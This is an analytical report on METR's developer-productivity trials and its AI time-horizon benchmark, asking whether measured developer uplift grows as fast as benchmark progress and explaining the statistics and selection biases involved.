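# Does measured developer uplift keep pace with AI benchmark progress?

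## What are developer uplift and the time horizon, and what would keeping pace mean?

Developer uplift is the factor by which artificial intelligence (AI) changes how much a software developer gets done, or how long a given task takes, compared with working without it. Researchers measure it by timing developers with and without AI tools, surveying them, or studying records of their work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that an AI system attempts alone. On software benchmarks, the system is usually an agent, which is a language model that can use a computer to read files, write code, run it and fix it over many steps.

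Agents now complete much longer software tasks than they did a few years ago, but this does not measure how much faster programmers work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has measured both. Its report on its second trial says it follows developer productivity because it is "an important input to AI R&D acceleration", the speeding-up of AI research by AI (METR, 2026). Whether uplift is rising as fast as benchmark scores is a separate question from whether anyone can still measure uplift well enough to know.

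### Uplift as a ratio of working times

The simplest measure of uplift is the time ratio, which is average task time with AI divided by average task time without it. A ratio below 1 means AI saves time. The reciprocal is a speed, the amount of work done per hour relative to working without AI.

| Change in task time | Time ratio | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| No change | 1.00 | 1.00x |
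| 18% less | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2x |
| 90% less | 0.10 | 10x |

The 19% and 18% are headline figures from METR's two trials. Taking 18% less time means doing 22% more work per hour, and the gap between time saved and extra work per hour widens quickly as the time saving grows. Going from an 80% time saving to a 90% one doubles the speed, from 5x to 10x.

The sign is even easier to misread. METR reports its trials as changes in task time, so the "speedup of -18%" in its February 2026 update means that tasks took 18% less time with AI. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* incorrectly reports time savings of 18% and 4% as slowdowns. A May 2026 METR note on task choice uses the opposite convention, in which +33% means a speed of 1.33x.

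To get a time ratio, METR has developers describe each task before they start it. METR then randomly assigns the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developer records how long the work takes. If developers chose for themselves, they would use AI where they expected it to help, so comparing their AI tasks with their other tasks would mix the effect of the tool with differences between the tasks. Random assignment spreads hard and easy tasks across both groups, more evenly as the number of tasks grows.

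The tasks done without AI make up the no-AI condition. To measure uplift, researchers divide the time taken on tasks with AI by the time taken on tasks in this condition. This works only if developers are willing to work without AI. If those who refuse, or the tasks they hold back, differ from the rest, the result suffers from a selection effect.

A different sample of tasks and developers would have given a somewhat different average. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a fixed share of repeated studies, usually 95%. METR's interval around the 18% saving ran from 38% less time to 9% more, or in speeds from 1.61x down to 0.92x. The range of speeds includes 1x, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a large one. The interval covers only sampling uncertainty, so it does not account for the bias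 that would arise if the developers who gain most from AI never enrolled.

### Doing tasks faster and doing more of value

Speed uplift is the change in how long a set of tasks takes. Value uplift is the change in how much useful work a person delivers, accounting for how AI changes which tasks they choose. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed gain is large. But the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so the gain in value is small.

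"A set of tasks" is ambiguous because it can mean the tasks a person would do without AI or the tasks they do with it. METR (2026), in its note on task choice, illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day and completes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

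On the old tasks, four of each, the work used to take eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33x. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5x. Both numbers are correct. An accompanying mathematical note from METR gives the general formulas:

$$\text{old-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad \text{new-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

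$t_j$ is the time one task of kind $j$ takes, $x_j$ is how many such tasks the person does, and the superscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after AI. The formulas differ only in whether they use the task quantities from before or after AI.

Value uplift lies between old-task and new-task uplift, under some simplifying assumptions. To calculate it, METR assumes that the value of the work equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The engineer's value then goes from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x. The three measures differ more when the tool saves more time. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, old-task uplift is 1.67x, value uplift is 2.24x and new-task uplift is 3x.

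The ordering assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps on each task. METR concedes that neither holds exactly, and that the inequalities could even reverse in practice. Still, the general direction seems right to expect, since people tend to shift towards tasks that AI has made faster. METR calls a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". METR (2026) estimated time savings from its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and treated the results as a soft upper bound on true uplift for this sort of reason. A tenfold time saving on the tasks people hand to an agent probably doesn't mean ten times the value.

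Developers in METR's randomized trials picked their own tasks, knowing that they might have to do any of them without AI. Their task lists were therefore probably somewhere between what they would have done before AI and what they would do with AI freely available, as METR acknowledged in the survey report.

### How a time horizon is computed

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, which are hard to compare across benchmarks and stop being informative once agents get nearly everything right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a unit that people can picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs.

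The measurement starts with how long tasks take people. METR assembled 170 tasks, later 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster by writing code for a graphics processor takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (For two attempts that is the square root of the product of their times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour.) Where it had no usable human times, it relied on estimates.

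Next the agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as $t$ grows. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon.

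Take an invented agent that succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve works in logarithms, where equal distances are equal multiples. An hour is four times 15 minutes, and four hours is four times an hour, so the halfway point is one hour, and that is the agent's time horizon. With natural logarithms the steepness comes out at exactly 1, and the formula reduces to $p = h/(h+t)$. That makes it easy to see what happens if later agents have longer horizons and the same steepness:

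| Human time for the task | Horizon 1 hour | Horizon 2 hours | Horizon 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% | 50% |

The horizon can also be calculated at other success rates. The one-hour agent has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

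The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, in human hours, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

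The time horizon also measures a task's length by how long it would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR's uplift trials instead time developers on open-source projects they already work on. So a "two-hour task" on the benchmark is a different amount of work from two hours of a trial participant's day.

### How fast the horizon grows

METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, the period in which the best measured time horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

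METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, put the doubling time at 130.8 days for models released from 2023 on, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2019, it was 196.5 days. METR gave no interval for this figure because it had not rerun the earliest models and used their old estimates instead. The original task suite gave almost the same figure, 195.8 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days.

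If the time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, it grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. If it doubles every 130.8 days, it grows by a factor of 6.9, with a range of 4.8 to 10.6 across that estimate's interval. Anyone who says that uplift is or isn't keeping pace has to specify which rate they mean.

The trend's slope is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The estimates are less reliable at the top of the range. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities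 are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Three senses of keeping pace

In the weakest sense, uplift keeps pace if both it and the time horizon rise. This would be true even if uplift rose only from 1.1x to 1.2x while the time horizon grew sevenfold.

A more useful claim is that a higher benchmark score reliably predicts higher uplift. The relation need not be linear or steep. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon added 0.1 to a developer's speedup, raising it from 1.2x to 1.3x and then to 1.4x. Uplift would grow far more slowly than the horizon, but a forecaster could still calculate uplift from the horizon. Testing this claim requires comparable uplift measurements across several generations of models. Two trials are not enough, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

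In the most demanding sense, keeping pace means that uplift and the time horizon grow at the same rate, so uplift also doubles every 131 days. If uplift starts at 1.22x, work that takes eight hours without AI would take about six and a half hours with it at first, under an hour a year later, and about eight minutes the year after that.

There is no good reason to expect uplift to keep pace with the time horizon. A time horizon is a length of task, and can grow from minutes to weeks without reaching a limit. Uplift is a ratio of working times for a person who also does work the agent doesn't speed up. If pull requests took METR's hypothetical engineer no time, the old day's work would still include four hours of documents, so old-task uplift could never exceed 2x, however long the horizon grew. Under METR's square-root formula for value, making pull requests 100 times faster would raise value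 only tenfold. New-task uplift would reach about 50x, but that measure is the one most inflated by tasks nobody would have bothered with before.

Each doubling of the horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. How much a doubling helps a developer also depends on their tasks. In the invented example above, going from a two-hour to a four-hour horizon raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 67% to 80%. A developer who mostly does one-hour tasks would notice that improvement but would hardly expect it to double their speed.

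## What did the first trial find in early 2025?

In METR's first trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the result in July 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did the work between February and June that year, most of it in February and March. This result is the baseline for any claim that METR's measured uplift has risen since then.

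### Sixteen maintainers and 246 of their own tasks

METR recruited developers who help run large, well-known projects, such as scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and GHC (the main compiler for the programming language Haskell). On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

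Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, ideally in tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each one then determined whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but could still use search engines. Developers didn't have to use AI on the AI-allowed tasks and could stop if they noticed it was slowing them down, so in principle the worst possible effect should have been about zero.

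Because developers described their tasks before the coin flip, METR was also measuring the hours spent on a fixed piece of work, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Developers reported their own hours, but the screen recordings gave a similar result. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' figures.

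### From task times to the 19%

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, well above the headline figure. By chance, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. METR allowed for this with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI among tasks with the same forecast:

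$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. $\delta$ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the formula doesn't explain.

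METR estimates $\beta$, the difference that AI makes to the logarithm of task completion time, so $e^\beta$ is the ratio of time with AI to time without it. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.174, since $e^{0.174}$ is about 1.19. Using logarithms also stops a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate.

Even inaccurate forecasts work here if they track how hard the tasks are. These did so fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and actual times on the tasks without AI. They can't bias the comparison, because developers made them before the coin flip.

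The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes zero. All 246 tasks came from 16 developers, and the interval became somewhat wider when METR resampled the developers as well as their tasks. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 19%, but the trial is strong evidence against the large time savings that almost everyone had predicted.

### What developers believed about their own speed

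| Estimate | Change in task time with AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less | 1.61x |
| The developers, before their tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

After weeks of timing their own work, the developers still overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about one and a half. But they had a good sense of which tasks AI would help with more. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

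In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt describes his experience as a participant. He works on stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing, and estimated in his exit interview that AI had sped him up by 20% to 30%. Cursor's agent had written one of his automated code-style rules almost perfectly on the first attempt. On another, it went in circles while he kept prompting it, and he later thought he should have thrown the code away. He suspects that people remember watching an agent build a working tool in seconds but forget the many small corrections.

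Burckhardt had already seen METR's result when writing that, so hindsight may have shaped it. Well-Typed (2025), a Haskell consultancy with two developers in the trial, published its account in April, before anyone knew the result. One of the two called AI "very useful" and planned to keep using it. He also said that its code was often plausible but built on the wrong idea, and that this was probably the biggest waste of time.

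Joel Becker, the trial's joint lead author, called developers' self-reports about AI "unreliable" in a podcast interview with McKenzie, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. But he said the experiment was too small to show that they are systematically too optimistic.

### Which explanations should fade as models improve

METR examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for ten. Many of the comparisons use small subsets of the tasks, and METR calls the analysis speculative.

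AI's unreliability is the explanation that depends most on the tools, so better models should reduce the time it wastes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings METR labelled, checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand.

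AI slowed the developers more on tasks they rated themselves expert at than on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. The developers' familiarity with their projects is part of the trial's setting, so a new model would still have to speed up experts who already work very fast without AI.

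Two other explanations depend on both the model and the project. The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that the AI made stray edits in unrelated code. The developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. A better model can navigate a million lines of code more competently, but it can't look up an unwritten reason, so that part of the problem will probably shrink more slowly.

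The fifth explanation is over-optimism about the tools, which would account for developers continuing to use them despite being slowed down. As the tools improve, this mistake should slow developers down less, even if they keep making it.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount to the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. These results count against the popular explanation that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said they had under-reported their experience and had over 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks cut the experienced group's estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

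Burckhardt also blames the procedure, arguing that recording the screen and timing a single task kept developers in "supervision mode", watching the agent when they could have been doing something else. The recordings suggest that this caused a modest part of the slowdown. Developers spent about 4% of their time on AI-allowed tasks waiting for output, whereas a 19% slowdown means that about 16% of the time on those tasks was extra. Burckhardt has since moved to Claude Code, which he leaves working in the background, so even this delay depended on how people used the tools at the time.

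METR also had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting alone in these projects, could often get the core of a task working but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works could count such an attempt as a success, even though a maintainer would still have to finish the job. This is one way benchmark scores can rise well before uplift does.

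The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and does not describe present ones. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025. Even then, the result applied only to experts working on mature projects, and Becker and colleagues said it was consistent with large speedups in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### How much a repeat could differ without any AI progress

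METR's interval allows only for sampling error. A new trial would also have different developers, projects and working conditions, and its true effect could differ for those reasons alone. van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, separate the two kinds of variation:

$$b = \mu + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the effect a trial measures, and $\mu$ is the average true effect across all similar trials. $u$ is how far this trial's true effect is from that average, $\tau$ is the typical size of $u$, and $\varepsilon$ is sampling error. A single trial contains no information about $\tau$, and people who read its result as "the" effect of a treatment are implicitly assuming that $\tau$ is zero.

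To avoid that assumption, van Zwet and colleagues estimated $\tau$ from 18,368 medical trials, grouped into 1,635 sets that each tested similar treatments. They then simulated trials with the same amount of variation. The usual 95% interval contained the trial's own true effect 95% of the time, but it contained the average effect across similar trials only 82% of the time. When the result was statistically significant, as METR's was, the interval contained the average effect only 63% of the time.

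If uplift trials vary as much as medical ones, applying this approach to METR's trial gives a 95% chance that the true time ratio in a new trial would lie between 0.50 and 2.43. If they vary as much as a smaller set of economics experiments, the range is 0.42 to 2.81. Tasks in a new trial could therefore take half as long with AI, or more than twice as long, even if AI had not improved. The approach also gives a probability of roughly three in four that the average effect in early 2025 was a slowdown.

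The exact ranges are doubtful because they depend on estimates of $\tau$ borrowed from medical trials. Those trials mostly measure effects on other scales, and their variation may not carry over to developers' working times. A repeat that keeps some of the same developers and most of the procedure should also differ less than an unrelated trial would. But assuming no variation between trials is harder to defend, because trials of AI coding help have disagreed widely. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found speedups of 56% and 21%, using assigned tasks and different tools.

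Variation between trials matters when inferring a trend from only two. If sampling error were the only source of random variation, a second trial as precise as the first would need a time ratio below about 0.96 to be distinguishable from the original 1.19. With a between-trial standard deviation ($\tau$) of 0.19 on the log scale, a middling estimate from the medical data, the ratio would have to be below about 0.67. The headline ratio from METR's repeat, 0.82, lies between those thresholds. Whether it counts as evidence of rising uplift therefore depends partly on how much such trials vary when the AI stays the same, which two trials with different tools can't show.

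## What happened when the trial was repeated with newer tools?

When METR ran the trial again in late 2025, developers were slightly faster on average when they could use AI, but the results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported both figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and spent most of the post explaining why they are hard to trust.

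### The design and the two estimates

METR began the second trial in August 2025, again randomly allowing or disallowing AI for each task. The 57 participants had a median of ten years' experience. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). That is about 14 tasks per developer, compared with 15 in the first trial, so the extra data came from having more developers.

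| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Time ratio | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 0.96 | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, largely because task times vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. One bug can take ten minutes and a similar-looking one a day, and developers' forecasts only partly account for the difference. In the group of ten developers, a handful of unusually hard tasks on one side of the comparison can shift the average a lot. At that group's precision, METR would have needed to measure a time saving of about 25% to exclude zero. The new recruits' interval is about half as wide, so a saving of 12% would have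 been enough, but the estimated saving was only 4%.

The new recruits' result is more informative about large effects because their interval extends only to a 15% time saving, or 1.18x speed. If they timed their work properly, AI didn't come close to doubling their speed on the tasks they submitted. It could still have doubled speed for people who didn't join the trial, or on tasks that participants withheld.

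### Why METR still expects a real speedup

METR (2026) nonetheless thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with participants and partly on a likely selection bias. Some developers wouldn't join, and others held back tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps those developers and tasks most, so METR regards its estimates of the speedup as a likely lower bound.

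The conversations are weak evidence by themselves, because developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. The argument about bias is stronger because it only requires developers to know where AI helps them most, not how much it helps, and in the first trial they had a good sense of that. But we can't tell from a likely lower bound how far above it the true effect is, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

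In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, so that trial may have overstated the slowdown for the same reason. Only the increase in this behaviour distorts a comparison between the two trials.

METR drew a firmer conclusion in its later *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for supporters and the public that covers December to February. There, METR says the new data suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration", and also calls the trial method unreliable. Since both intervals include zero, the estimates alone don't support the firmer wording, which also depends on the argument about bias.

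### What changed besides the models

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Projects | Large, mature and popular | More varied, including smaller and newer ones |
| AI tools | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, with growing use of agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex |

Lower pay probably affected the results by changing who took part. Someone who dislikes working without AI might put up with it for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR thinks more developers declined to take part or held back tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because of the pay cut.

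METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of repositories, some of them small, young or "greenfield", meaning that the developers were building something new instead of changing old code. The size and maturity of the projects seemed to be part of the reason for the slowdown in the first trial, so the change of projects alone should have helped the new recruits gain more from AI than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller, at 4% compared with 18%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that project size and maturity contributed to the slowdown, but the second trial doesn't support that idea either.

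Developers had also had more time to learn the tools. For the first trial, METR gave participants only basic live training in Cursor. During 2025, more open-source developers began using agents in their ordinary work. Someone who has learned which tasks to give an agent, and when to give up on it, could save more time even with the same model.

Less practice at working without AI could have a similar effect on the time ratio. Suppose a developer who used to need 60 minutes for a task without AI now needs 66 because they are out of practice, while their time with AI hasn't changed. Measured uplift then rises by 10%, even though the AI is no better. This would look the same in the trial as an improvement in the tools.

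Agents also made working time harder to record. A developer can start an agent, do something unrelated, and come back to check the result. Some participants told METR they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken. For example, a task might take 40 minutes by hand but, with an agent, 10 minutes of instructions and checking plus 30 minutes in which the developer does other work. The time ratio is 0.25 if the developer records only the 10 minutes, but 1 if they record all 40, which would show no speedup.

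Some participants also said that their finished work differed when they used AI, for instance in code quality or in how much documentation and testing they added. A time ratio is a fair measure of speed only if the work done with and without AI is roughly the same. METR considered the timing and quality problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

### What the returning developers and the new recruits can each show

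The returning developers are the only people METR has timed in both trials, so their average time ratio can't have fallen simply because METR recruited a different sort of person. The ratio fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. If the two trials are treated as independent and sampling error is the only source of variation, METR's intervals imply a fall of roughly 5% to 50%. The change between the trials is therefore clearer than the 18% saving on its own. It could still be due to variation between trials of the size that van Zwet and colleagues found in medicine.

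A flaw in this comparison is that the 1.19 comes from all sixteen original developers, but only ten came back. If AI had slowed those ten by 10% and the other six by 36%, the overall slowdown would still have been about 19%, but the returning developers' ratio would have fallen by 25%, not 31%. The better baseline is the same ten developers' result from the first trial.

Those ten developers had also changed since the first trial. They had gained experience with AI and with METR's procedure. They probably also knew their projects better, which in the first trial was associated with getting less help from AI. And they had chosen to return for a third of the earlier pay, to a trial that required them to do about half their tasks without AI. One of the original developers told METR, when invited back, that they were "torn" because they wanted to help but really liked using AI. Those who agreed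 to return are probably less attached to AI than those who declined, and may gain less from it.

METR didn't time the new recruits in early 2025, so their results can't show a change since then. They are a better guide to how much AI was helping open-source developers in late 2025, because there are nearly five times as many of them and they work on a wider range of projects. Comparing their ratio of 0.96 with the first trial's 1.19 mixes the effect of newer tools with the effects of different people and different code.

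A higher uplift in the second trial could come from better models, better software around them or more skilful use, and neither group's results isolate the models' contribution. To isolate it, METR would have had to give some participants the early-2025 tools again, so that people with the same experience were using old and new AI at the same time.

### Differences between tasks and between developers

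METR released the data, and the blogger TFD (2026) used it in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look for tasks and people that AI had helped more than average. Across the whole sample, TFD found that tasks took 6% less time with AI, but gave no confidence intervals. Averaging METR's own two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives about 6%, with a range of roughly 16% less time to 5% more. Even the combined data from all 57 developers doesn't rule out that AI had no effect on task time.

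TFD grouped tasks by how much time developers expected AI to save, based on forecasts they made before they knew whether they could use it. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. As in the first trial, their forecasts gave some idea of where AI would help most.

The 12% figure is tentative. TFD got odd results from the raw difference between the forecasts, and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger gap. The gap might also partly reflect task length, because the threshold selects long tasks. A 50-minute job can't count as having a large expected saving, even if the developer thinks an agent could do it in a minute.

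TFD estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls the estimates towards the group average, most strongly for developers with little data. This reduces the influence of a lucky run of easy tasks. The developer AI helped most took an estimated 25% less time with it, or worked 1.33 times as fast. That is still the largest of many noisy estimates, so it could easily be too high.

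TFD also tried a rough correction for the missing people and tasks. It assumes that the trial missed half of the tasks and half of the developers, and that the missing ones resemble those AI helped most:

1. The gap between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points, so the missing tasks get a saving of 13% instead of 6%. The average of the two is 9.5%.
2. The missing developers start from the 25% of the most helped participant. The same adjustment for tasks gives 32%, and an average of 28.5%.
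3. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD's own figure is 20%, and rounding probably accounts for the difference.

A 20% time saving means working 1.25x as fast. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large effect, and does not present the result as a best guess. The estimate can still be too low, because it assumes that everyone who is missing would gain as much as the most helped participant. If the developers who refused to work without AI gain far more than anyone who took part, reweighting the participants' data cannot show it.

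### Misreadings of the result

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that the repeated trial showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, fewer than a fifth of the participants, and its confidence interval includes a slowdown. The estimate for all participants is a third as large. METR did not present either figure as a reliable measure of current uplift.

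Other accounts claim there was no second trial. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that METR tried to repeat the study in February 2026 but could not because developers refused to take part. In *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, VibecodedThis (2026) writes, "The follow-up never happened." Bowley corrects the 18% claim but also writes that METR couldn't complete the experiment.

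METR published the results in February 2026. The trial had been running since August 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, recorded around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks, already more than the 246 tasks in the entire first trial. Some developers refused to take part, and METR decided to change the trial's design, but by then it had data on more than three times as many tasks as in the first trial.

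The estimated change in task time with AI was +19% in the first trial and -18% for the developers who returned for the repeat, so a slowdown became a time saving. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" because it mixes two sign conventions. Its table lists -19% for the first trial, where the minus sign means a slowdown, and -18% for the returning developers, where the minus sign follows METR's convention and means a time saving.

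## Why do experts decline to work without AI, and how does that distort the result?

Experienced developers increasingly turn down trials like METR's because they would have to do about half their tasks without a tool they expect to save them a lot of time. This was METR's main reason for calling its second trial unreliable, but there were others. Some developers joined but held back certain tasks. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and some couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had done other work while an agent ran.

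A developer who refuses to join or withholds a task before tasks are assigned changes what the trial measures, but random assignment still divides the remaining tasks fairly. Problems that arise after assignment can make the comparison unfair.

| Problem | Before or after randomization | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers declined to join | Before | Probably lowers it |
| Developers withheld tasks | Before | Probably lowers it |
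| Developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | After | Lowers it if they abandoned the slowest tasks |
| Developers did other work while agents ran | After | Lowers it if they counted the waiting, raises it if they left out some of their own effort |

### Developers and tasks that never entered the trial

METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. One participant said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much by hand, and compared working that way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

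Refusals don't bias the result for the developers who joined. But those who refused probably gain more from AI, so the result probably understates the gain for developers in general.

Withholding tasks causes the same bias within one developer's work. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I found I am actually heavily biased sampling the issues," and described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Those times are the developer's guesses, but if they are right, the ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.1 on such tasks, far below anything METR measured.

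The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld, so someone who withheld one task in 20 counts the same as someone who withheld half. METR thinks only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks are missing, which limits the bias. TFD's rough correction assumes that half the tasks are missing, so it is more severe than the survey implies.

### An invented example with ten tasks

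In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. The developer withholds the three that AI would speed up most.

| Task | Minutes with AI | Change in time | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 10% longer | Yes |
| 2 | 63 | 5% longer | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | None | Yes |
| 4 | 60 | None | Yes |
| 5 | 57 | 5% less | Yes |
| 6 | 54 | 10% less | Yes |
| 7 | 48 | 20% less | Yes |
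| 8 | 30 | 50% less | No |
| 9 | 18 | 70% less | No |
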